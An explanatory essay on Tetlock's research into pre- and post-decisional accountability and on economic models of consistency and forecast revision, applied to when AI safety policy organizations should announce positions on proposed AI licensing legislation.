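# Accountability before and after a decision, and when AI safety organizations should announce their views

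## What accountability, commitment and updating mean

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify a judgment to someone else. Since the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have studied how this expectation changes the way people think. In their account, the effect depends heavily on whether people learn that they are accountable before or after they make up their minds. This makes the research relevant to AI safety organizations, which often publish opinions on questions that nobody can yet answer with confidence. The term here covers research groups, advocacy groups, funders and company teams whose stated purpose includes reducing risks from advanced AI.

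Suppose a policy group in Washington with six staff leans toward supporting a licensing law that Congress is considering. The law would require a company to get a federal license before training an AI model above a set level of capability. The group can publish an endorsement this week, or study the question for three months and publish its view then.

The group is imaginary, but real ones faced much the same choice in September 2026. Congress was about to leave for a long recess, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a bill to set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Anyone who wanted to influence such a vote had to speak quickly. Some groups do. Roll Call's June article on another draft bill, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption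 of state laws* (2026), already included a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But a group that speaks this early may commit itself on a text it has not read. Senate negotiators that September were also drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, but no text was public, and they were still discussing how much power the government would hold (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

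The closest real counterpart to the licensing law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced as forthcoming legislation on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but it does not define "advanced." In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the draft bill would let the head of the new agency set the definition and move the threshold as the technology advanced. A group that endorsed the bill from the summary alone could not have taken this into account. A group that waited could still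 have been heard on the bill, which by Wilkins's account was gaining momentum after the November election, but it would have had no influence on the September negotiations.

### Accountability and its audience

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers treat accountability as a set of questions about who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences. In the licensing case, an analyst answers to the director for a memo on the bill. The director answers to the board for the decision to endorse it, and the group answers to its funders and to the congressional staff who rely on its advice. The ground rules may be strict (a written justification with sources) or loose (a conversation over lunch), and the penalty for a bad answer may be a moment's embarrassment or the loss of a grant.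 The wording of the request may also matter. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that only a few words separate a demand that people defend their views from a friendly request to help others understand them, though researchers have not fully worked out how such signals affect decisions.

The audience is the people to whom one must justify the judgment. Suppose the group's largest funder has campaigned for licensing for years. The staff know what this funder would like to read, and they can satisfy the funder by agreeing. If they must instead defend their conclusion to three outside reviewers who have never spoken publicly about licensing, they can't rely on agreeing, because they don't know the reviewers' views. Many real audiences fall between these two. For example, the group can guess a senator's opinion from past votes, but it may guess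 wrong.

Under process accountability, the audience judges how a person reached a conclusion. For the licensing law, it might consider whether the staff read the bill, consulted its critics and stated their uncertainty. Under outcome accountability, the audience judges whether the conclusion proved right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a pure form in which the audience ignores how the person reached it.

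### Commitment, and accountability before or after a decision

Commitment means having stated a view in a way that makes it awkward or difficult to change. It comes in degrees. An analyst who tells a colleague that licensing sounds sensible can take it back the next morning. Once the analyst's group endorses licensing on its website, a Senate office may quote the endorsement and a funder may pay for a campaign based on it, and the group would then have to explain a reversal to both. Joint statements can be even harder to back out of. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI among its endorsers, alongside trade unions and religious organizations. An endorser that changed its mind would have to withdraw its name from a public list or remain listed as supporting a text it no longer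 believed.

A person can be committed to a view without being accountable for it, or accountable before being committed. A director who decides in private and expects no questions is committed but has nobody to answer to. An analyst who has no opinion yet, but learns that she must present her conclusion to the board next month, is already accountable. This is pre-decisional accountability, because she forms her view knowing that she will have to justify it. Post-decisional accountability is accountability for a view that a person has already settled on or stated.

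The group may settle on a view long before it publishes one. If it publishes its endorsement this week, its staff will already have a position to defend as they learn more about licensing over the next three months. If it waits three months but the director makes up her mind in the first week, she will spend the rest of the study period preparing to defend her conclusion. And if nobody will ever question the group's reasoning, three months of study involve no accountability. Waiting therefore does little by itself. Tetlock's research, if it applies to organizations, favors a period in which the staff have not yet decided and know that informed people will question them at the end.

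### Updating

Updating is changing a belief or its probability in response to new evidence, by the amount the evidence warrants, which can be calculated.

Suppose the group is 70% confident that the new licensing agency could review applications within its legal deadlines. In the second month of study, a staff member finds that a similar regulator abroad missed most of its deadlines. The group estimates that it had a 20% chance of finding such evidence if its belief is true and a 60% chance if its belief is false, so the evidence is three times as likely if the belief is false.

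Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the belief is true in 700, and 20% of those, or 140, produce the discouraging report. It is false in the other 300, and 60% of those, or 180, produce the report. The group has seen the report, so it is in one of these 320 situations. The belief is true in 140 of them, so the group's confidence should fall to 140/320, or about 44%. This is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to apply using odds. The report is three times as likely if the belief is false, so odds of 7 to 3 in favor become 7 to 9.

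A group that went from 70% to 60% would have updated in the right direction, but too little. That change implies that the report was only about one and a half times as likely if the belief were false as if it were true, when the group itself had estimated that it was three times as likely. A group that fell to 20% would have updated too much, because that change implies a ratio above nine.

Outside an experiment, researchers seldom know how strong a piece of evidence is. They can instead wait for the outcome and compute a Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The version used here adds the squared errors for the two possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. If the agency misses its deadlines, a forecast of 70% that it would meet them scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, and a forecast of 44% scores about 0.39. If the agency meets its deadlines, the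 forecaster who ignored the report and stayed at 70% scores better, with 0.18 against 0.63. A single result is therefore a poor guide to who updated well. If the group judged the evidence correctly, the 44% forecast would average about 0.49 over many such cases, and the 70% forecast about 0.63.

### Positions, predictions and strategies

An organization's position is what it thinks should be done, such as "Congress should pass the licensing law." Its prediction is what it expects to happen, such as "There is a 44% chance that the agency will meet its deadlines." Its strategy is what it plans to do itself, such as "We will spend next year drafting license conditions, and we will take no money from AI developers."

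The fall from 70% to 44% changes the group's prediction but does not determine its position on the law. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons, but who can issue different warnings on the same evidence because they differ in how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a real case. Two policy groups can likewise agree on 44% and disagree about the law, because one worries more about a slow regulator and the other about unlicensed models. So when a group keeps its endorsement after bad news, an observer cannot tell whether the staff ignored the news or took it into account and still thought the law worth the risk. If the group had published its probability before and after the news, the observer could at least see whether it changed.

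### Tetlock's finding and two gaps

People think more self-critically when they expect to justify a view they have not yet formed to an audience whose opinions they do not know. If they have already stated the view, they mostly look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

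Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested for three responses to accountability. In conformity, people move their stated view toward what they know the audience thinks. In pre-emptive self-criticism, they work out the objections critics might raise before taking a stand. In defensive bolstering, they think of reasons why a view they have already taken is right. Staff who haven't yet decided on the licensing law, and who don't know their reviewers' views, have reason to ask what a small developer would say against it. Once their endorsement is public, they have reason to collect arguments from people who agree with them.

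Tetlock and colleagues measured integrative complexity, a 1 to 7 score for how many sides of a question a text recognizes and how well it connects them. A memo that mentioned only the safety benefits of licensing would score 1. One that also recognized the cost to small developers, but didn't relate the two points, would score about 3. To score 5, the memo would have to relate them, for instance by explaining why the benefits outweigh the costs only for the largest models. The score does not measure whether people change their minds. A writer could be 70% confident in the law both before and after writing any of these memos. In the 1989 experiment, volunteers wrote down their thoughts on policy issues, but the experimenters did not then give them new evidence and record how much their views changed.

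More complex thinking might well improve updating. A person who has already worked out what would count against licensing should find it easier to recognize such evidence. But more complex thinking might also lead people to give weight to things that deserve none. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability improved people's probability estimates, and others in which it made them easier to distract with information of little predictive value. It would take separate experiments to find out whether pre-decisional accountability brings people closer to the 44% in the example.

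Organizations also differ from individuals. Tetlock and Mellers's definition could apply to a whole government as well as to one person, but their chapter covers only the pressures on individual analysts. In a policy group, one person may study the bill, another decide and a third defend the decision to journalists. The person who studied the bill can change her mind while the group's published endorsement stays the same. The group also answers to several audiences at once, knows the opinions of only some of them, and tries to persuade them as well as satisfy them. Tetlock told Beck that there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world for reasons like these.

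The design of the experiments adds to the difficulty. Patil and colleagues observe that experimenters have usually not told participants what their evaluators regard as good reasoning, whereas organizations tend to have settled norms about it. An employee who knows the approved way to reason may simply follow it, and then is no longer under pressure to think of every possible objection. Chang and colleagues add that most of the earlier studies lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

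Professionals may also respond differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which account, research and creative staff from several agencies took part. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability did not always lead the staff to emphasize the most accurate information, and it could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. For a policy group's staff, those people might be funders and allies who have already made up their minds about licensing.

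## Theories of why the timing of accountability matters

Tetlock explains the timing effect with the social contingency model, which he proposed in a 1985 chapter and restated in the 1989 paper with Skitka and Boettger. Economists later reached a similar prediction by arguing that people avoid changing their minds because others would take the change as a sign of low ability. Both theories imply that an early public statement slows later changes of position, but they differ on whether the statement affects what people believe or only what they say.

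### The social contingency model

By the mid-1980s psychologists had learned a good deal about judgment from laboratory experiments, but they had mostly ignored the people decision-makers answer to. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, Tetlock proposed to study the decision-maker as a politician. He assumed that everyone has to answer to somebody, that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, and that they save effort when they can.

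The model arranges conformity, pre-emptive self-criticism and defensive bolstering in a decision tree. An analyst who has already committed herself to a view of the licensing law will defend it. An analyst who has not committed herself will conform if she knows what her audience thinks. If she doesn't know, she will criticize her own reasoning before she takes a stand.

Each branch follows from people's wish to win approval with little effort. Agreeing with an audience whose opinion is known takes a minute, while weighing the arguments could take weeks and might lead the analyst to a conclusion the audience dislikes. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. On this account, people criticize their own reasoning only when they can't take the shortcut, so a single remark that reveals the audience's opinion could stop them from doing so.

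Commitment makes both conformity and self-criticism less attractive. An analyst who endorsed the law last month and now shifts toward a skeptical audience's view may look as if she lacks the courage of her convictions, as Tetlock and colleagues put it. She protects herself better by finding reasons why she was right. If the decision has also turned out badly, trying to justify it can lead people to put more resources into the failing policy. In an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, decision-makers who had little job security and faced a skeptical board did this most.

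Knowing early that they will have to justify their views does not prevent people from bolstering them. In the 1989 experiment, all the accountable volunteers knew this from the start, but those who stated their views before writing down their thoughts still bolstered those views.

Tetlock and colleagues don't expect every case to fit only one branch. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its opinion and move toward that guess while also criticizing her own reasoning, which would produce a complex position somewhere in the middle. Someone facing a known audience might move toward its view in public and also come to accept part of it in private, or her private view might not change. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts," in which people adopt the audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone.

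A moderate position can also come from laziness. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who don't know their audience's views could choose the middle of the scale to keep any disagreement small. If the policy group published a cautious statement that licensing has benefits and costs, readers would have to examine the reasoning to tell whether the staff had thought hard or only avoided offending anyone.

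### Discomfort and impression management

Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why people defend a view instead of quietly dropping it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict. A director who has endorsed the licensing law and then reads that a similar foreign regulator missed most of its deadlines can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the foreign case is irrelevant. According to the impression-management explanation, she defends the endorsement because she wants other people to think she is competent and principled.

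The explanations make different predictions about private commitments. Suppose the director writes "support the law" in a notebook that nobody else will read. She can still feel the conflict between the note and the new report, so dissonance theory predicts some bolstering. If she cares only about other people's impressions of her, she has no reason to defend what she wrote and can cross it out.

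Tetlock and colleagues predicted that a private commitment would make people's thinking somewhat simpler, because of discomfort alone, and that accountability would simplify it further by adding the need to impress. In their experiment, commitment reduced the complexity of people's thoughts only when it was combined with accountability.

This result seems to favor impression management, but the researchers regard that explanation and dissonance theory as complementary. They suggested that people who expect a conversation become more aware of themselves, and so notice inconsistencies they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the audience triggers the discomfort, and dissonance theory can also explain the result. The two kinds of explanation are often hard to tell apart. *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research* reviews evidence that psychologists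 sometimes confuse motives to maintain an inner state with motives to get something from other people.

An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by canceling the conversation after people had committed themselves but before they wrote down their thoughts. People should then stop bolstering if they were only preparing to impress someone, but might well continue if they felt uncomfortable about the inconsistency.

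If bolstering comes only from the wish to impress others, the policy group's staff can safely write down private first estimates in the opening week and compare them later, but if it comes from discomfort, even a private estimate could bias the rest of the study. Tetlock told Beck that bolstering, which he traces to the older research on dissonance, arises when people must account for something they can't undo. This suggests a partial remedy, since a first estimate that the staff expect to revise should do less harm than one they regard as final.

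### Consistency as a signal of ability

Economists have modeled the wish to impress in more detail. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over several periods and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates new information at first, but eventually becomes unwilling to change the investments in response to it.

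Li (2007) explains the mechanism in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*. Able managers receive more precise information, and the market tries to infer how precise a manager's information is from the changes in his investments. A large early move away from what everyone expected suggests that he knows something, and it doesn't reflect badly on him because he had no stake in the common expectation. A large later move suggests that his own earlier choices were wrong. Prendergast and Stole relate their result to research on cognitive dissonance, although their manager would behave this way even without inner discomfort.

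Their model also differs from Tetlock's account in what it predicts about the first statement. Tetlock predicts that an uncommitted analyst who faces an unknown audience will produce a balanced view. In their model, she has a reason to announce 80% when she believes 70% if she wants to look like a fast learner. An organization with no track record might then overstate its first forecast and later find the exaggeration hard to withdraw.

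*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) offers a simpler model in which people make the same choice twice. "Strong" people know the right choice from the beginning, while "weak" people rely on imperfect evidence. Strong people never have a reason to switch, so an audience that sees someone switch concludes that the person is weak.

The licensing example fits this model if the analyst must say publicly, now and again in three months, whether the agency will meet its deadlines. She first thinks there is a 70% chance that it will, so she says yes. The discouraging report lowers her estimate to 44%, so switching to no would give her a 56% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point, repeating yes instead of switching lowers her expected score by an eighth of a point.

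Now suppose the audience thinks half of all analysts are strong. If she switches, the audience concludes that she is weak. If she repeats her first answer, it still thinks there is a 50% chance that she is strong. She will repeat her answer if having the audience be certain she is strong would be worth at least a quarter of a point to her, because half of a quarter is an eighth. In general, she sticks to her first answer when α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*, where α is the share of strong people, β is the value she places on reputation, and *l* is her current probability that the first answer is right.

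If every analyst reasons this way, they all repeat their first answers, and the audience can't judge ability from consistency. Weak analysts avoid exposure but don't appear more able than the others, and the audience loses the information their second answers would have given.

In Falk and Zimmermann's account, the audience can be the person making the decision. People may forget the evidence they once had but remember what they did, and judge their own character by it. A private commitment could then matter even to someone who cares only about reputation, because her reputation includes her own opinion of herself. This makes the economic account more similar to dissonance theory, although Falk and Zimmermann expect the pressure to be especially strong when other people are watching.

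The model's main weakness as an account of forecasting is its assumption that strong people know the answer with certainty. Nobody knows, for example, whether an agency that does not yet exist will meet its deadlines. Li assumes instead that able experts also start with imperfect information, and she finds that changing one's mind can signal ability if able experts learn faster than mediocre ones. Being consistently right earns an expert the best reputation and being consistently wrong earns the worst, so repeating the first answer is a gamble. Mediocre experts are more willing to take it because they have less confidence in their later information. When clients' decisions depend heavily on accuracy, the reward for being consistently right is large enough that many mediocre experts gamble, which makes an expert who changes her mind more likely to be able than one who doesn't.

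Li's result depends on which experts improve faster. If mediocre experts do, both kinds repeat their first report, which makes the second useless. The penalty for changing one's mind also depends on what the audience knows. Falk and Zimmermann note that if everyone can see that circumstances have changed, sticking to an old view looks rigid or even stupid. They think this is why politicians take such trouble to explain what changed before they announce a new position.

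### How far a published forecast moves

The analyst in Falk and Zimmermann's model can only repeat herself or switch. An organization that publishes probabilities can also move part of the way. Jain (2018), in *Sluggish Forecasts*, assumes that economic forecasters want to avoid two things, large errors and large revisions. Each carries a penalty equal to its squared size, and a weight, λ, sets how much the revision matters relative to the error. The forecaster's best announcement is then a weighted average:

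new announcement = (true belief + λ × last announcement) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the policy group has published 70%, now believes 44%, and gives equal weight to the penalties for misstating its belief and for revising its estimate (λ = 1). Its best announcement is the midpoint, (44 + 70) / 2 = 57%. Announcing 44% would be completely candid but would require a 26-point revision, for a penalty of 26² = 676. Staying at 70% would avoid the revision but misstate the group's belief by 26 points, for the same penalty. Announcing 57% is 13 points from each figure, so the total penalty is 13² + 13² = 338. A group that cared a third as much about revisions as about errors would announce about 50%. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate of how real organizations behave.

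If the group published again the next month with no new evidence, it would average 44% with its last published figure, 57%, and announce about 50%. The month after, it would announce about 47%. Its published forecast would drift downward for months, although the staff's belief had changed only once. A group that foresaw these revisions would move a little further at the start. Under Jain's formula, it would announce about 55% if it expected to publish once more and minded the later revision as much as the present one.

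The shading makes the published forecast less accurate. If 44% is the right probability, a forecast of 57% would average a Brier score of about 0.53, compared with 0.49 for the honest forecast. It also misleads anyone who tries to learn from the change. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that other people's changes of mind can provide information about whether evidence exists or how good it is. A Senate aide who saw the group go from 70% to 57% would infer that the new evidence was less than twice as likely if the agency was going to miss its deadlines as if it was going to meet them. The group thinks it was three times as likely. The aide could recover the 44% by doubling the size of the revision, but only if she knew how much the group disliked revising.

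The shape of the penalty for revising a forecast also affects when forecasters update. A squared penalty is tiny for small revisions, so a forecaster always moves a little. *Lumpy Forecasts* presents a model with a fixed penalty for any revision, however small, in which a forecaster keeps her old number until it is far enough from her current view to justify a change. An unchanged forecast on an organization's website could then mean either that nothing had happened or that the staff's belief had moved too little to justify an update.

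Forecasters may dislike revisions for several reasons. Müller and Kirchgässner (2006), in *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?*, suggest that forecasters don't want to admit mistakes. Jain cites the economist William Nordhaus, who thought that accurate but jumpy forecasts would "drive customers crazy." Nordhaus also suggested that forecasters hold on to familiar ideas, in which case they may sincerely believe the numbers they publish. Slow-moving forecasts alone therefore don't prove that forecasters are hiding their beliefs.

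### Shaded statements and bolstered beliefs

In the illustration, the staff still believe 44% and publish 57% knowing it is too high. Bolstering could lead them to publish the same number sincerely. They might spend three months collecting arguments for the law, decide that the foreign regulator failed only because it had too little money, and come to believe 57%. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligence Analysis*, draw a similar distinction for intelligence analysts, between accountability that influences what they say they think and accountability that influences how they actually think.

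A confidential poll of the staff could help distinguish shading from bolstering. If they trusted the confidentiality, staff who had shaded their forecast would answer 44%, and staff who had bolstered their belief would answer 57%. Staff can also do both. If bolstering had left them at 60%, and they then shaded their forecast halfway toward their earlier statement, they would publish 65%. A poll would show the 60%, which is still 16 points above what the evidence supports. Shading might also turn into bolstering over time, because staff who publish 57% will have to justify that number to journalists and funders, and may come to believe their own arguments.

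The remedy for shading is to penalize honest revisions less. A funder could reward accurate forecasts and stop treating reversals as failures, and the group could explain what it had learned since its last announcement. Li examines a more drastic remedy, in which the client asks for a single report after all the evidence has arrived. The expert has no earlier statement to protect, so she reports her best estimate. But the client loses the information in the early report, and Li finds that sequential reports are better when the decision requires a very precise estimate. Asking for both reports at the end would not solve the problem, because the expert could make the first one match the second.

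Confidentiality and better incentives do less for staff who have bolstered their belief, because they don't have a more accurate number to reveal. The group has to protect these staff members' thinking before they commit themselves. The 1985 chapter singles out the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" as a method worth investigating. Advocates from different parts of an organization argue the case in a balanced debate while the leaders keep their own views hidden. The advocates therefore don't know their audience's opinion, which is a condition for self-criticism in the social contingency model.

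Once the group has endorsed the law, it could give new evidence to an analyst who had no part in the endorsement. The analyst would have no earlier view to defend, but the model predicts she would conform if she knew the director hoped to keep the endorsement. The director would have to keep her preference from the analyst, which is difficult when it is already on the group's website. Someone outside the group, with no obligation to the director, may be better placed to judge the evidence.

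## Experiments on thinking before and after taking a stand

Tetlock's model drew partly on two experiments he published in 1983. In one, he varied when people learned they would have to justify themselves, and in the other, what they knew about their audience. His 1989 experiment with Skitka and Boettger added another variable, whether people do their thinking before or after they state a view, which matters more to organizations that publish opinions.

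### The murder trial and other early experiments

In one of the 1983 experiments, Tetlock had students act as jurors and judge a murder suspect called "Mister Grey," as Schillemans (2022) recounts in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. Some students learned before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, others learned it only afterward, and a third group did not expect to justify it. Without accountability, students gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability removed this effect and improved the students' memory of the evidence. But Psych Safety notes that accountability made students more careful with the evidence only if they knew before seeing it that they would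 have to justify their verdict.

In principle, the order of the evidence should make no difference. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, hears testimony that is three times as likely if Grey is guilty as if he is innocent, and then hears an alibi that is three times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Her confidence in his guilt should rise to 75% and return to 50%. If the alibi comes first, it should fall to 25% and return to 50%. But if she treats whichever she hears second as only one and a half times as likely, she will finish at 67% when the testimony comes first and at 33% when the alibi does.

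The trial experiment is therefore closer to a test of updating than most of the research that followed it. The test is incomplete, because a juror who underrated every piece of evidence equally would also reach the same verdict whichever order the evidence came in. It was also small, with 72 participants, or about 24 in each of the three groups if Tetlock divided them evenly.

The students who learned late had probably already interpreted the evidence in light of their first impression of Grey and could only reconsider what they remembered. An analyst would be in a similar position if she read three months of material on the licensing law before hearing that reviewers would question her.

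In the other 1983 experiment, some participants expected to justify their opinions to a person they knew to be liberal or conservative, and others to a person whose views they did not know. Psych Safety reports that those who knew the person's views shifted their stated opinions toward those views, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the person's views kept their own opinions and thought in more complex ways. Tetlock and colleagues mention that people who resisted a known audience's views also thought in more complex ways than those who gave in.

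In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) repeated the trial's comparison with a task that had right answers. Volunteers saw how a real person had answered 16 questions on a personality test and predicted how that person had answered 16 others. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions described the person in more complex terms, predicted more accurately, and had more realistic confidence. Those who learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers did worse on all three measures. In earlier research, making the task more important had increased overconfidence, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from caring more about the task.

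### How the 1989 experiment worked

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 volunteers to eight conditions of about 40 people each. The volunteers gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, introducing tuition at the University of California, and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons.

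The experimenter promised all the volunteers that nobody could trace their written answers and that researchers at another institution would analyze them. A quarter of the volunteers expected no audience. The rest learned that they would also have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. A third of these volunteers heard nothing about the other participant's views, a third heard that the person was consistently liberal, and a third heard that the person was consistently conservative.

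Half of the volunteers in each group spent five minutes listing their thoughts and feelings about each issue, and then rated each policy on scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. The other half rated the policies first and listed their thoughts afterward. The volunteers who expected a conversation knew that their partner would see their ratings and that they would discuss mainly those ratings, so rating a policy committed them to a position. Those who expected no audience rated the policies anonymously, so their ratings didn't commit them in this way.

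### Scoring the thoughts

Two scorers rated the integrative complexity of what each volunteer wrote. A volunteer whose text on capital punishment scored 1 called it barbaric, said that a civilized society does not kill its citizens however terrible the crime, and wondered why some people could not see this. Another, whose text scored 3, felt that some crimes deserved death but worried that courts would execute innocent people. A third, whose text scored 5, explained that people disagree because some think of the victim and others of the criminal, and supported executions only for especially vicious crimes in which guilt was certain. No text earned a 7, which required an awareness of complex trade-offs between values.

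The score depends on an argument's structure, not its conclusion, so an opponent of the death penalty could have scored 5 and a supporter 1. But the volunteers were mostly liberal, and their conservative thoughts often qualified an otherwise liberal argument. As a result, people who listed more conservative thoughts tended to have higher complexity scores, while the number of liberal thoughts made almost no difference. In this group, the score partly measured whether people mentioned the side they didn't favor.

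Only one of the two scorers was unaware of the researchers' hypotheses and of which condition each text came from. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the unaware scorer's number. If the scorers worked independently, every final score is therefore one that the unaware scorer gave, and the other scorer's expectations could not have affected the results.

The researchers also measured how one-sided the thoughts were by dividing the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, by the total number of thoughts. Someone who listed three liberal thoughts, one conservative thought and one neutral thought would score 3/5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the thoughts were all liberal or all conservative. One-sidedness had a correlation of −0.80 with complexity, so the two measures don't provide independent evidence.

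### Complexity before and after a rating

The table shows the average results for all eight groups. Complexity and the ratings both run from 1 to 7, and higher ratings are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Average rating, thoughts first | Average rating, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
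| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting to talk to a stranger with unknown views raised the complexity of people's thoughts from 1.56 to 2.05 when they wrote them down before rating the policies, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 when they rated the policies first.

Tetlock and colleagues reported F values of 15.51 and 11.43 for these differences. An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. For two groups of equal size, the difference in standard deviations is 2√(F/N), where N is the total number of people in both groups. Each comparison included about 80 people, so the effects are roughly 0.9 and 0.75 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider large.

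For an organization that knows it will face questions in any case, the relevant comparison is between the two groups with an unknown audience, which scored 2.05 and 1.39. This difference is even larger, about 1.1 standard deviations.

The differences look smaller in points on the scale. If every text had scored either 1 or 3, the averages would mean that, among people who wrote first, 28% of texts recognized a second side when the writers expected no audience and 53% when they expected an unknown audience. Among people who rated first, the share would have fallen from 32% to 20%. The real texts also received other scores, so these percentages only illustrate the size of the effect.

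All eight averages are close to the bottom of the scale, and even the highest is well below 3. The experiment therefore provides evidence that accountability can lead people to notice a second consideration, but little evidence about whether it helps them work out how several considerations fit together. The low averages may also understate the bolstering, because a person who would have scored 1 anyway could not score any lower.

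The evidence for bolstering is weaker when the audience was conservative. After rating first, volunteers who expected a conservative audience scored only 0.17 below those who expected no audience (F = 2.70). The paper reports a probability of .05, but that is correct only for a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. A two-sided test gives about .10. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but this comparison would not be convincing by itself.

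An unknown audience had a more consistent effect on people who wrote first. The effect was statistically significant for three of the four issues and went in the same direction for the fourth, tuition.

### Private commitments

The finding that commitment alone did not simplify people's thinking comes from the volunteers who expected no audience. They scored 1.64 when they rated first and 1.56 when they wrote first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (One passage of the paper gives these two averages the wrong way round.)

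The anonymous raters did not write simpler texts after marking a scale. This rules out the explanation that people bolstered because marking a scale used up their interest in an issue or left them with less to say about it.

The result seems to support the idea that the policy group's staff could safely write down private first estimates of whether the licensing agency will meet its deadlines. But marking an anonymous form is a much weaker commitment than, say, a director's decision to hire staff for a campaign. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

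The other reason is that the content of the thoughts did change. In this mostly liberal group, volunteers who expected no audience listed an average of 1.75 liberal thoughts per issue if they wrote them before rating the policies and 2.26 if they wrote them afterward. Conservative thoughts fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.71. The researchers found a clear increase in liberal thoughts across all the audience groups combined, but did not test it separately for people who expected no audience. So even a private rating may have led people to think of more arguments for their own side.

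The experiment also had no group in the staff's situation. The staff would keep their first estimates private but would know that reviewers would question their final conclusion. In the experiment, everyone who expected questions also knew that their partner would see their ratings. Testing whether a private estimate is harmless when people expect to be questioned later would require a new condition, in which people rated the policies privately, wrote down their thoughts and then gave a second rating for discussion.

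### Time to think about a known audience

People who knew their audience's views made different use of the time before rating. Volunteers who wrote before rating gave an average rating of 5.49 if they expected a liberal partner, 4.37 if they expected a conservative one, and 4.80 if they expected nobody. Among those who rated first, the partner's views made no reliable difference.

People conformed only after they had spent time on the issues. Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity in both halves of the experiment, because they thought of it as a mental shortcut. The shift was smaller once the researchers accounted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. The researchers concluded that the volunteers had tried to understand their partner's perspective and worked some of it into their own view.

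A period of study could therefore increase conformity in the policy group. If the staff know that their largest funder wants licensing, a statement written after three months of preparing to answer to that funder may be closer to the funder's view than one written immediately. They might also sincerely believe what they wrote, since they would have collected real arguments for it.

A known audience that disagreed with most of the group had a more useful effect. Volunteers who wrote first and expected a conservative partner were about as balanced as those with an unknown audience, scoring 0.74 for one-sidedness compared with 0.75. The groups that expected a liberal partner or no partner both scored 0.82. However, volunteers who expected a conservative scored 1.76 for complexity, significantly below the 2.05 for an unknown audience.

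Disagreeing with the audience did not always make people self-critical. When the partner was liberal, volunteers who took more conservative positions wrote more complex thoughts than those who took more liberal ones. But when the partner was conservative, volunteers who stayed liberal did not write more complex thoughts than those who moved to the right. The researchers attribute this to the liberal atmosphere around the study. A person whose friends and colleagues all agree with her may feel little need to examine her views because one stranger disagrees. Staff at a safety organization who all agree about licensing might respond the same way to a single skeptical reviewer.

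### Two meanings of timing

In the murder trial experiment, Tetlock varied when people learned that they were accountable. In the 1989 experiment, everyone who was accountable learned this at the start, and he and his colleagues varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after rating the policies.

The trial suggests that the policy group's staff should know about the reviewers before they start reading about the licensing law. But the 1989 experiment suggests that knowing won't help much if they publish an endorsement before thinking the question through.

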